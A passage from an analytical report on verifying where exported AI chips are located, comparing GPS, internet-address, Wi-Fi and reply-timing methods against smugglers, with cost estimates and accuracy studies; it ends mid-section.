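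A location claim could also expire after a set amount of computing work instead of a set number of days. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which a chip may perform a set amount of work before it shuts down or slows until it gets a new license. If renewal required a fresh location proof, a chip that spent two months in a crate would use none of its allowance, whereas under a calendar rule its claim would lapse and it would look suspicious. But the chip itself must enforce the limit, which is a much bigger step than signing a random number. For chips that are legitimately switched off, the unsigned memo takes the simpler approach of having owners report events such as resale and decommissioning.

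### Choosing the size of the region

A claim about a larger region reveals less about the site but misses more moves. Suppose the Malaysian firm's chips are in Johor. "Outside China" would become false if they went to Shanghai, but stay true if they went to Singapore or Penang. "In Malaysia" would also become false if they went to Singapore, though timing can't reliably tell the two sides of the strait apart. "Within 50 km of a landmark in Johor Bahru" would become false if they went to Penang, but stay true if they went to Singapore, which is inside the circle. This last claim reveals the most about the site, yet it still misses a move across an international border. Distance from a point is useful as evidence for one of the other two claims, but it is a poor claim on its own unless the license is for a particular campus.

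How much a region reveals depends on how many buildings in it could plausibly hold the chips, not on its area. Epoch AI's public list of large data centers has 96 sites, two of them in Malaysia, so saying that a very large cluster is in Malaysia comes close to revealing its address. A ten-megawatt installation like the firm's could be in many more places. If a small country has only one suitable building, naming the country reveals the site, and only an excluded-country claim or a list of several countries would keep it private.

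The verifier must also not be allowed to add regions as it goes. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidate sites, so seven well-chosen questions are enough to identify one site out of 96. The parties should agree beforehand on a short, fixed list of regions.

### Users, owners and other chips

No wording of a location claim shows who is using the chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for a US company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, with the same location in both cases. The November rule's threshold for renting to Chinese-headquartered companies is roughly 760 H100s. If the Malaysian firm's five thousand chips were H100s, it could exceed that threshold by renting out about 15% of them to such companies,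 without moving any.

Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, concludes that Congress should drop location tracking and monitor customers and their behavior instead. The example doesn't support going that far, because renting a chip in Singapore and smuggling it to Shanghai are different violations, and a location check is meant to catch the smuggling. The unsigned memo acknowledges that its system can't detect cloud use from permitted countries or chips that China makes for itself.

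A location claim does not reveal a sale that leaves the servers in place, because the chips have not moved. The claim also covers only the chip that replied to the location check. Proof that chip 4417 is outside China is no evidence of where chip 4418 is, even if both left the factory in the same box.

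## Why GPS, internet addresses and Wi-Fi cannot carry the proof

Phones find their position using satellites, Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and their owners usually want that position to be correct. But an operator that has moved its chips to Shanghai wants the reported position to be wrong, and it owns most of the equipment between the chip and the verifier.

In their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) required any method of locating exported chips to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only two methods currently meet all four criteria: physical inspections, and timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. CSET rejected inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's location from the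 networks it connects to. It judged all of these insufficiently secure, and some also insufficiently verifiable or accurate.

Repeatability matters because chips can move after passing a check. The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that were first installed in data centers in unnamed countries, inspected there by server companies, then dismantled and shipped to China. The account appears in *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a joint paper by the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks.

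### Satellite positioning

GPS satellites and those of the European system Galileo broadcast the time and details of their orbits. A receiver compares the arrival times of several signals to compute its position, usually to within 3 to 100 meters, according to IAPS. The signals travel only one way, so the satellites have no record of who receives them. The verifier therefore has to rely on a report from a receiver that the operator owns.

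The signals themselves are also easy to fake. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional civil signals have published formats and no encryption, so a forger can imitate their content and timing and make a receiver compute any position. IAPS puts the cost at as little as $200. Forged signals already affect users who want accurate positions. The European Commission (2025) described daily errors of hundreds of kilometers, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

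A dishonest operator may not need to forge anything to hide where its chips are. Satellite signals often can't get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers notes, so the receiver would need an antenna outside, and it would compute the position of that antenna. An antenna on a warehouse roof in Johor would give the roof's correct position even if the chips were in Shanghai.

A chipmaker could build a GPS receiver into the accelerator and have the chip sign the result. This would probably add little to the accelerator's cost. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon studied embedding location tracking in 2020 and found that it would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. But the operator would still supply the cable that brings the signal indoors, so the chip could put a valid signature on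 a false position.

Satellite positioning also does badly on limited disclosure, because an honest operator's coordinates identify its building.

### What Galileo's authentication fixes

On 24 July 2025 Galileo began offering a free defense against forged signals, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each participating satellite adds short tags to its navigation message, which contains the orbit and clock data. Galileo computes the tags with a secret key and broadcasts the key only afterward. A receiver stores the message and its tag, waits for the key, then recomputes the tag and checks that it matches the stored one. Receivers reject any tag that arrives after its key is public, so a forger cannot wait for the key and then use it to make valid tags. Receivers can trace each key back to a root key that Galileo has signed.

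In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy of Hexagon, which makes satellite receivers, describe how a prototype performed at a Norwegian jamming trial in September 2023. OSNMA raised an alarm whenever the testers forged the navigation message or its tags. When they rebroadcast genuine signals, OSNMA passed the messages as authentic even though the receiver's position was false. It was working as designed, because the messages were authentic, but a receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to compute its position, and OSNMA does not authenticate those.

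The service is also less available among tall buildings. In the same engineers' tests in Calgary, the receiver could authenticate messages 99.87% of the time on an open rooftop but less than 79% downtown. The shortfall came from missing data rather than false alarms.

Galileo's next authentication service, the Signal Authentication Service, will cover part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. Galileo encrypts that part, and the receiver records a short piece of it and checks the recording once the matching key is published. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and encryption across nearly the whole constellation was planned for 2026. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues still described the service as under development.

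Even that service won't by itself catch a faithful rebroadcast. According to *Assessment of a Low Power Offset BPSK Component for Spreading Code Authentication*, no technique that relies only on the satellite signal can do so, although authentication can help a receiver that also runs other checks. For example, rebroadcast signals arrive late, and Pirsiavash and colleagues note that a receiver with an outside source of time could detect the delay. But for a chip, that source would have to be one the operator can't tamper with.

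The more serious problem is that OSNMA protects a receiver's owner from outsiders, and here the owner is the firm that BIS is checking. Under the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), the service does not guarantee the position a receiver computes, because that depends on the equipment, and Galileo has no current plans to certify receivers. A ship's captain can buy a good receiver and trust it, but BIS would have to trust one that the firm holds.

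### Internet addresses

Every message that reaches a verifier over the internet has a return address, and several companies sell databases that match these addresses to places. The companies compile the databases from registration records, lists that networks publish about their own addresses, and sometimes their own measurements. A database stores one location for a whole range of neighboring addresses. If the network that owns a range supplied the location, a lookup may only repeat that network's claim.

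*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four IP geolocation databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries, mainly from schools and volunteers' measuring devices. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile ones. In Asia, more than half the entries were off by over 100 km. Yet each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time, which would seem accurate enough for a coarse location claim.

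The results are much worse for servers in hosting and carrier networks, which probably resemble an AI data center more closely than a school does. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) checked databases against public test servers whose owners advertise their locations. IPinfo's database placed 96% of the servers in the right country, while three competitors' databases placed 56% to 65% correctly. These figures are for IPv4, the older type of address. For the newer type, IPv6, IPinfo's figure was 69%. Leung and Gasser both work for IPinfo, and they used the company's timing measurements to discard servers with implausible advertised locations. That could favor IPinfo a little, but they discarded only 56 of more than 2,700 IPv4 addresses, far too few to explain the gap.

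Even a perfect database of internet addresses would locate only the point where traffic leaves the operator's network, which may be a long way from the chip. Companies route traffic through distant offices for ordinary reasons, so an honest firm in Johor could appear to be in Singapore. Private networks and proxies also let anyone choose an exit in another country, which a dishonest firm in Shanghai could use to appear to be in Johor. GeoComply acknowledges on its product page, *Location verification for export controls*, that address databases alone do not provide the assurance export compliance requires.

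### Wi-Fi and mobile networks

Wi-Fi positioning locates a device by the access points near it. Each access point broadcasts an identifier, and a phone sends the identifiers it receives to a company such as Apple, which looks up where other devices have detected them. IAPS puts the accuracy of this and similar radio methods at roughly 50 to 500 meters in most urban areas, but says that using them would typically require adding an antenna to the chip.

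Wi-Fi identifiers don't prove when they were collected. An access point doesn't sign a new random number for each device, so someone could record a list of identifiers in Johor and send it later from anywhere. The operator can also move the access points in its own building. IAPS concludes that such methods, like GPS, have a well-established record of insecurity and manipulation, and advises against relying on them alone for AI chips.

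Wi-Fi location databases are also a privacy risk. Rye and Levin (2024), in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, showed that an outsider with no special access could collect access-point locations worldwide from Apple's system within days. They used the data to follow devices into and out of war zones in Ukraine and Gaza. Apple and some manufacturers have since introduced protections, but an operator that wants to keep its site private still has good reason not to send a verifier the identifiers of the access points in its halls.

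The one real advantage of mobile networks is that a phone company, rather than the operator, records which towers a device has used. The Malaysian firm's carrier could independently confirm the location of a modem and its SIM card, but nothing forces the operator to keep those in the same building as the accelerators.

### Routes and neighbors

A verifier can also examine topology, the pattern of connections around a chip, by tracing which networks carry traffic toward it. If the last public network is a Malaysian carrier, that supports the firm's claim. This is somewhat better evidence than an address because the operator can't easily rearrange other companies' networks. But the visible route ends where the operator's private network begins, and that network could cross a border.

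Clues along the route are also easy to misread. Leung and Gasser found a router with "mct", the airport code for Muscat in Oman, in its name, but its reply times placed it in North America. Network engineers choose these names for their own convenience, and nobody has to keep them accurate.

Inside a data center, each chip could report which other chips it is connected to. If 200 of the Malaysian firm's 5,000 chips were stolen, the remaining 4,800 would have different neighbors. These reports are useful against piecemeal theft, provided the chips sign them. They wouldn't help much when a whole system moves at once. Each chip in Gigabyte's 72-chip system could still have reported the same 71 neighbors from Shanghai.

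### When several weak signals help

GeoComply doesn't propose relying on any of these signals alone. Its product uses timing as the main evidence, also detects proxies and unexpected movement, and is meant to supplement a company's existing export checks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise treats checks on a chip's location, user and use as parts of one enforcement regime. The argument for combining checks is that a smuggler who has to defeat several spends more and makes more mistakes. Feldgoise agrees that added costs could deter some smuggling, but told Tavenner that nobody can know how much.

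ASF and GeoComply also point to sanctions enforcement. The US Treasury recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places, and US agencies have issued billions of dollars in fines over such services in the past five years. Regulators can therefore make good use of imperfect evidence. But a bank is expected to take reasonable care over customers who may be lying, and it can satisfy its regulator even if it misses a few. The soundness standard for chips is stricter because it has to hold even when the company answering the questions is itself lying.

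How much the signals add depends on whether they can fail separately. Suppose a chip in China has probability pᵢ of passing check i. If the checks are independent, its probability of passing three of them is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If an operator has a one-half chance of defeating each of three independent checks, the chance of defeating all three is one in eight. If a single trick defeats all three, the chance stays at one half. If the operator can defeat every check at will, the chance is 1, however many checks the verifier adds.

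Requiring more checks also means wrongly rejecting more chips from honest firms. If three independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of those chips, and the verifier requires a chip to pass all three, about 14% of them will be rejected.

The argument for combining signals is therefore good when they come from different parties and the smuggler is careless, as some are. Kondi traced restricted chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records, none of which a cloud firm in Johor controls. IAPS thinks GPS and network evidence are probably secure enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, such as one under strict supervision, but not for one with even a moderate incentive to cheat.

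Agreement among location signals does not prove where an accelerator is when one party supplies them all. An operator with a room in Johor can supply a local internet address, a true satellite position, a genuine list of nearby access points and a Malaysian carrier without having any accelerators there. The four signals agree because they all describe that room, so a verifier that counted them as independent confirmations would be badly overconfident.

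A failed weak check can still be very informative. A smuggler has little reason to fake a Chinese address, so if a chip registered to the Malaysian firm replies from a Shanghai address, that warrants at least a phone call. A reply from a Johor address should barely change the verifier's assessment, because an honest firm and a competent smuggler would both produce one. Weak signals are therefore useful for deciding whom to investigate, but not for clearing anyone.

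### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in advanced chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. Reuters reported this in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The shipments included equipment from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD.

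A hidden tracker probably depends on the same satellite or mobile signals as a phone. It is stronger evidence because the government controls it and the smuggler doesn't know it is there, but that advantage ends when someone finds it. The tracker also stays with the box or server it is hidden in, so someone can remove the chip and leave the tracker behind. A tracker suits an investigation of a particular shipment, but the Malaysian firm couldn't use one to prove where its chips are running month after month. A tracker that worked well would also give the government the exact route and address without the firm's consent.

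## Timing a chip's reply to servers at known places

Reply times are harder to fake than a satellite position or an internet address because an operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Delay-based location verification, which some sources call ping-based, relies on that limit.

### The exchange, step by step

Suppose that chip 4417 is in the Malaysian firm's building in Johor and that the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The unsigned memo that builds on IAPS's study describes an exchange that runs roughly as follows:

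1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark and presents a certificate from its maker, which tells the landmark which public key belongs to it.
2. The landmark sends a fresh random number as its challenge and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature. It discards any reply with a wrong signature, however fast it was.
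5. The landmark repeats the exchange with new numbers and keeps the lowest time.

The memo suggests about 20 tries, a figure it takes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which added signatures to the ordinary tools for timing internet connections. Meanwhile, the first landmark passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the claimed location, and each takes its own measurements.

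Congestion can delay a reply, but nothing can make one arrive early, so the lowest of the 20 times is the closest to the real travel time. Keeping only the lowest doesn't weaken the proof, because each time sets a valid limit on the chip's distance from the server and the lowest sets the tightest.

The chip doesn't need a clock, since the landmark times the reply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant governance hardware, describes a method that reverses these roles. The chip contacts a landmark without identifying itself, times the answer and reports only that it is in an allowed area. That would disclose less about the site, but the verifier would have to trust a clock inside the operator's building. If the operator could slow that clock, every reply would seem quicker and the landmark would seem closer.

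### From milliseconds to kilometers

Let d be the distance from the landmark to the chip, and v the fastest speed at which a signal can travel between them. The challenge takes at least d/v to reach the chip, and the reply takes at least d/v to return. The chip also spends some time p on its answer, and p can't be negative. The round-trip time (RTT) is therefore at least the sum of these:

RTT ≥ d/v + p + d/v ≥ 2d/v

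Rearranging gives the distance bound:

d ≤ v × RTT / 2

The challenge and the reply don't have to take the same time. If the challenge takes 1 millisecond and the reply takes 5 milliseconds because it follows a longer route, the upper bound on the chip's distance still holds because it depends only on the total time. Estimating the chip's actual distance, rather than an upper bound, would require an assumption about how the total divides between the two.

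Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows up to 100 km between the chip and the server. Light travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which allows up to 150 km.

Suppose the Singapore landmark's lowest round-trip time for chip 4417 is 3 ms. The chip is then at most 300 km away if the signals traveled through fiber, and at most 450 km away if they traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A 300 km disc around the landmark covers Johor and part of Sumatra and ends just short of Kuala Lumpur, while a 450 km disc includes Kuala Lumpur. Both discs end far short of China, so the chip is outside China on either assumption.

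The building in Johor might be only 25 km from the landmark. Light in fiber would make that round trip in 0.25 ms, and the other 2.75 ms would have gone to detours, network equipment and the chip's own work. This extra time makes the disc much larger than it needs to be, but the building is still inside it.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A landmark server can't use reply time to distinguish a distant chip from a nearby one whose reply was delayed. A reply that takes 40 ms could come from a chip 4,000 km away, or from one in the next room whose owner held the reply back or whose internet provider sends traffic through another country.

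Ordinary networks produce such delays without anyone cheating. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times farther from Seoul. It also describes how a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km to reach a city 7,500 km away.

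A landmark's measurement should therefore set only a maximum distance to the chip, which places the chip inside a disc around the landmark, and never a minimum distance, which would make the disc a ring. When several landmarks measure the same chip, the chip must be where their discs overlap, and a slow reply adds a disc so large that it rules out little or nothing.

Some methods for locating ordinary internet addresses break this rule by looking for the position that best fits all the measured delays, so a slow reply pushes the estimate away from the landmark. That works reasonably well when nobody is interfering, but an operator can steer the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. Sheng and colleagues say that traditional methods focus on reducing noise and are very vulnerable to people who deliberately break the protocol.

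To pass, the operator needs a quick reply from at least one well-placed landmark server, so slowing the replies won't help a smuggler. AI Frontiers notes that the delay could also make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe.

### Physical speed and typical speed

The physical bound is often too loose to be useful. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a forum post, uses a published round trip of 10 ms between Microsoft's cloud regions in Seoul and Busan, which are about 325 km apart. In 10 ms, a signal could reach a point 1,000 km away and return through fiber, or 1,500 km away through air. A circle of either radius around Seoul covers a large part of eastern China.

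Calibration shrinks the disc by assuming signals travel at a typical speed instead of the fastest possible one. A common choice in internet geolocation is four ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10 ms round trip gives a radius of about 670 km. Other methods fit a curve to real measurements. In the version the unsigned memo recommends, landmarks time one another over known distances, and the verifier draws a curve with about 95% of the results below it. The curve gives the greatest plausible distance for each delay.

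The smaller, calibrated disc can lead the verifier to clear a chip that is actually in China. Suppose a landmark in Osaka gets a reply in 10 ms. The nearest part of China, in Jilin province, is about 960 km away, so the calibrated disc of 670 km stops almost 300 km short of it and the verifier would clear the chip. The fiber disc of 1,000 km just reaches Jilin, and the 1,500 km disc includes Shanghai, so a verifier using either physical bound would not clear it. A chip in Shanghai could reply in 10 ms only over an almost direct radio or laser link, because ordinary fiber would take nearly 14 ms even in a straight line. A chip in the nearest part of Jilin would need only an exceptionally direct fiber.

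About one honest pair in twenty was farther apart than the 95% curve allows. That error rate may be acceptable for honest users, but it is a poor guide to smugglers, who can choose their connection. They could rent dark fiber, a private strand in an existing cable, to avoid congestion and many detours. IAPS very roughly estimates the rent at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Signals on a private strand can exceed a calibrated speed but not the fiber bound, because they still travel through glass.

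Radio, satellite lasers and hollow-core fiber could all carry signals faster than the bound for ordinary fiber assumes. IAPS thinks that switching between fiber and radio at each end might add too much delay to make radio worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument for using fiber speed in most places, but it depends on what equipment exists, whereas the limit based on the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, does not.

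The argument for calibration is that the strictest bound, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, would fail many honest operators. In IAPS's informal experiments with real network times, honest operators' chips near a landmark often replied too slowly to pass, perhaps more than half the time. If most failures are innocent, officials will soon stop investigating them.

The verifier can still use both speeds. It can clear only the chips that pass on the physical bound, then use the calibrated distance to decide which of the rest look ordinary and which to check first. But passing only on the calibrated distance does not prove where a chip is. Putting a landmark closer to the chip would help more than any choice of speed.

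### The time a chip spends signing

The measured time includes the chip's processing time as well as the signal's travel time. If the chip takes 1 ms to sign its reply, the radius of the disc it could be in grows by 100 km for a signal in fiber or 150 km for one in air. The added distance hardly matters in Singapore, but it would make a check near the Chinese border useless.

The figures for how long a GPU takes differ enormously because some cover only signing and others cover a whole attestation run. A guess in the forum post puts signing at less than 1 ms. *Confidential compute attestation guide*, from the cloud company io.net, gives 45 to 60 seconds for a first attestation run and 30 to 45 seconds for later ones. Those runs include fetching and checking reference files, so signing is probably a small part of them. If a landmark timed a whole 30-second run, the result would show only that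 the chip was within 4.5 million km, which rules out nowhere on Earth.

An obvious remedy is to measure the signing time in a laboratory and subtract it. If the landmark subtracts an allowance of a milliseconds, the bound becomes:

d ≤ v × (RTT − a) / 2

This holds only if no one can produce the signature in less than a. Suppose the landmark allows 5 ms for signing, but an operator gets the chip to answer in 1 ms. The remaining 4 ms is slack that can cover extra signal travel, so the chip could be 400 km farther away than the check allows in fiber, or 600 km in air. The landmark would therefore need to subtract the shortest signing time anyone could achieve, including by running the chip faster than its maker intended. That is much harder to establish than the average.

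The longer a chip's computation takes, the more travel time an operator can hide by speeding it up. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a secret key. Each run of their test takes about 2.9 seconds. Making it 1% faster would free 29 ms, enough for the chip to be another 2,900 km away by fiber. Tee and Happel note this risk and add that an operator could also hide extra travel time in the normal variation between runs.

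The forum post instead suggests that the landmark time an ordinary, unsigned ping to the chip's internet address, then time a signed exchange and subtract the first time from the second. Congestion should cancel out, leaving the signing time plus the travel time for any extra distance between the reported address and the real chip. A difference above the signing time measured in the laboratory would be suspicious.

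The operator can distort this measurement because its own equipment answers the ping. If the equipment delays its reply by 10 ms, the difference shrinks by 10 ms and the extra distance disappears. To catch this, the post suggests comparing the ping with times for neighboring addresses, but the operator may control those too. The method could help to spot faults or a change in an honest firm's network, but its result isn't safe to use in a distance bound.

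The simplest safe choice is to subtract nothing from the measured time. In the Singapore example, the 3 ms includes the signing time and still shows that the chip is far from China.

### A quick reply, then a slower signature

When a few milliseconds matter, the landmark can time a very simple reply and have the chip sign afterward. Cryptographers call this distance bounding and have studied it for uses such as access control, where a door should open only for a card right beside it.

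The chip first picks a secret random number r and sends the landmark a commitment to it. The landmark then sends its own random number c and starts timing. The chip combines the two numbers bit by bit (c ⊕ r) and sends back the result. A processor can do this in far less than a microsecond, so it adds almost nothing to the disc's radius. The landmark stops its clock when the result arrives. After that, the chip reveals r and signs a record of the whole exchange, which can take a full second without affecting the measured distance.

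The chip can't reply before c arrives, because the right answer depends on c. Another machine can't reply on the chip's behalf unless it has r. The commitment prevents someone from sending a meaningless number early, waiting for c, and then claiming whatever value of r makes the early answer correct.

The chip can commit to a separate r for each of the 20 tries and sign all of them together at the end, so the landmark has fewer signatures to check.

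Delaying the signature creates a new weakness, because only r has to be within the disc, whereas signing inside the timed period requires the secret key to be there. If r leaks to another machine, that machine can answer quickly from Singapore while the chip signs later in Shanghai. The chip therefore has to generate r, use it and sign the record inside the same protected hardware, and the signature must cover the version of the software that performed these steps.

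On present servers, there is a real concern that the server's ordinary processor, its CPU, could answer for the GPU, because a GPU doesn't normally talk to the internet by itself. Intel's documentation says that the driver on the server supplies the GPU's attestation evidence, and the operator runs that server. According to the unsigned memo, the CPU is likewise expected to run the location protocol, but it should only pass along messages that the GPU has signed. Passing messages along adds delay without harming soundness, but if the CPU answers for the GPU, the reply proves only where the CPU is. The memo says newer products that limit how far apart the CPU and GPU can be reduce the problem.

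### Where the landmarks go

For a landmark L and an excluded region X, the distance bound sets a time limit. A reply clears the chip only if it arrives in less than:

2 × d(L, X) / v

The table gives this limit for several cities, using the approximate distances from the earlier discussion of borders. The last column shows the farthest an honest chip could be from the landmark and still pass the stricter limit, assuming its connection ran at the typical four ninths of light speed and it signed instantly.

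| Landmark | Must rule out | Limit at the speed of light in air | Limit at the speed of light in fiber | Reach over a typical connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | China | 13 ms | 19.5 ms | 870 km |
| Tokyo | China | 7.2 ms | 10.8 ms | 480 km |
| Seoul | China | 2.5 ms | 3.8 ms | 170 km |
| Hanoi | China | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms | 60 km |
| Seoul | North Korea | 0.3 ms | 0.4 ms | 18 km |

A landmark's reach is always four ninths of its distance to the excluded region, so landmarks can be sparse far from that region but must be dense near its border. One landmark in Singapore could serve much of peninsular Malaysia. A landmark in Seoul couldn't show that a chip in Busan is outside the excluded region, so Busan would need its own. Real connections can also be slower than the table assumes. In IAPS's example, a round trip between Tokyo and Osaka, about 400 km apart, took 9.3 ms, which is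 under a third of light speed.

IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to monitor chips worldwide. It would put several on each continent far from the restricted countries, and one in each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. This network would only show that chips are outside restricted countries. AI Frontiers gives a higher figure, fewer than 500, for a network that would locate chips accurately anywhere.

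An estimate of several dozen landmarks looks optimistic if the verifier insists on using the speed of light in air, because the reach near China's borders is so short. The estimate is more plausible at fiber speed, except for places like Hanoi, where a few extra landmarks or an inspection could fill the gap.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, show how much a nearby landmark can matter. They timed connections to rented GPUs from public measuring points (landmarks) and assumed that signals travel at fiber speed, so each time limited the machine's location to a disc around the landmark. For a machine said to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, 30 landmarks returned times, but the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km and the test couldn't rule out Reykjavik. For another machine, they used a much larger set of measuring devices run by volunteers. One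 nearby device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which gave a disc with a radius of 79 km.

One of the 169 devices in that second test recorded a reply time under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered position. Its owner had probably registered the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay could discard it because its result was inconsistent with the other 168. If a landmark's recorded address is wrong, even an accurate timing measurement gives a disc around the wrong point, so the verifier needs to confirm where its own servers are before relying on them.

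A hacked landmark is more dangerous because it can report any reply time. If one quick reply is enough to clear a chip, a single hacked landmark can clear every chip. Requiring two landmarks under separate control to clear each chip would reduce that risk but need more servers. IAPS suggests running only the location software on the landmarks and keeping them in locked racks. It also warns that Chinese agents could more easily reach servers inside China. An excluded-country check has little need for landmarks there, because a quick reply to a landmark outside China clears a chip.

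Within a city, the best place for a server is a data center connected directly to the internet providers that chip owners use. The unsigned memo advises against sites that reach those providers through a cloud company's private network, which can add delay. The extra delay wouldn't let a smuggler pass, but it would leave honest firms less time to reply.

### Firmware and the H100 prototype

A chip needs three things to take part: a secret key, a way to sign challenges with it, and software to exchange messages with landmarks. Recent Nvidia chips already have the first two. Nvidia puts a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and says the key is never exposed to software or the host system. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update needed to add the messaging software would be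 much work.

A basic check could therefore run on chips that customers already own, and CNAS recommended in June 2025 that chip designers add one in software. The quick-reply version is more demanding because the protected part of the GPU would have to answer a challenge itself before signing. Whether an update could make existing chips do that depends on design details that outsiders mostly can't see.

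Operators also have to trust the update, and the verifier has to know that they haven't removed the update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that H100s appear to have protection against reloading older firmware, but considers this protection probably not secure enough, so some mechanisms might need new chips. It rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible and allows two to four years for it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods* puts it among the measures that could be ready in about one year, which seems fair for a basic check in selected countries but too short for one that has to withstand a determined operator.

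IAPS says that someone has successfully prototyped a "rudimentary" form of the method on H100s, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a successful demonstration. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites working prototypes as proof that the technology is feasible. These reports are good evidence that an H100 can sign a landmark's challenge and that the landmark can time the reply. But IAPS and the Action Fund give no signing times or error rates. They also don't say whether anyone tried to cheat the check, and a demonstration on a cooperative server can't show how it would fare against an owner who wants to defeat it.

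The firm in Johor would also have to let the landmarks' traffic through its firewall, since data center firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside. A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so a site with no internet connection couldn't take part, and neither could a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. Timing can therefore detect a diversion only after it has happened.

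### What it would cost

IAPS's 2026 report estimates the cost of the firmware at under $1 million and that of the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It attributes both figures to IAPS's original 2024 study, but that study's estimates are much lower. The 2024 study estimates that the whole system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but calls these figures extremely tentative.

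At those prices, 50 landmarks would cost $75,000 to $150,000 to install and $100,000 to $325,000 a year after that. The newer range may be higher because it covers a much larger network. Across 500 landmarks, it would come to $5,000 to $25,000 each per year, which could pay for better security as well as more servers. The 2026 report doesn't show its calculation, so this explanation is a guess.

The higher range is the more sensible one to budget for, because a network that companies' chip supply depends on will need guarding and regular repair. It is still cheap, since $12.5 million is about 0.2% of the value of the chips smuggled into China in 2024, which the Action Fund puts at $5 billion to $7 billion. Neither cost estimate appears to include salaries for the people who would follow up when a chip fails the check, and these could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

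## How accurate timing has been in tests, honest and adversarial

Since at least 2004, researchers have been locating internet computers by timing their replies. Almost all published error figures come from ordinary servers whose owners were not trying to cheat. A few studies looked at owners who lied, and very few timed AI chips.

Most tests report the median error in the estimated position, but an export check needs an upper bound on the chip's distance. A method can have a small median error and still be easy to fool.

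### Tests on honest computers

In 2004 Bamba Gueye and colleagues published constraint-based geolocation, which locates a computer within the area where the landmarks' discs overlap. Later systems such as Octant (2007) and Spotter (2011) used better models of how delay relates to distance. By 2015 the best median errors were a few kilometers, according to *CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, which cites Spotter. All three systems assume that the landmarks are honest and that the target doesn't manipulate its replies.

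The most relevant honest test is in *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), which used Nym, a network that passes messages through many servers to hide who is talking to whom. About 3,460 Nym servers had installed the VerLoc software. VerLoc has no trusted landmarks, so the servers time one another in randomly chosen pairs, sending 200 probes and keeping the lowest time. The median error on the live network was 60 km.

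Kohls and Diaz also simulated 1,000 servers in 15 European countries, each timed against at least 80 others, with delays drawn from real internet measurements. The median error rose to 103 km and the average to 122 km. VerLoc placed 92% of these honest servers in the right country. Most of the mistakes were probably between small neighboring countries.

The unsigned memo takes its figure of a median error below 100 km from this study. The figure is correct for the live network but not for the simulation. Elsewhere the memo describes the result as accuracy "within a 100km radius", which is too strong because up to half the errors could be larger than the median. The memo does acknowledge that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs to be tested.

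The memo's other evidence is *BFT-PoLoc*, from 2024, which located computers to within 100 km "for a large fraction of the area" it covered, with a focus on the United States. According to the memo, this took 450 landmarks. A regulator would need to know which parts of the area that fraction included and how accurate the results were in the rest.

### Rented AI chips in 2026

The best public measurements on AI hardware are Alpay and Alpay's June 2026 timings of rented GPUs. For each machine, they checked whether the claimed site and each of 11 false sites fell inside every landmark's disc.

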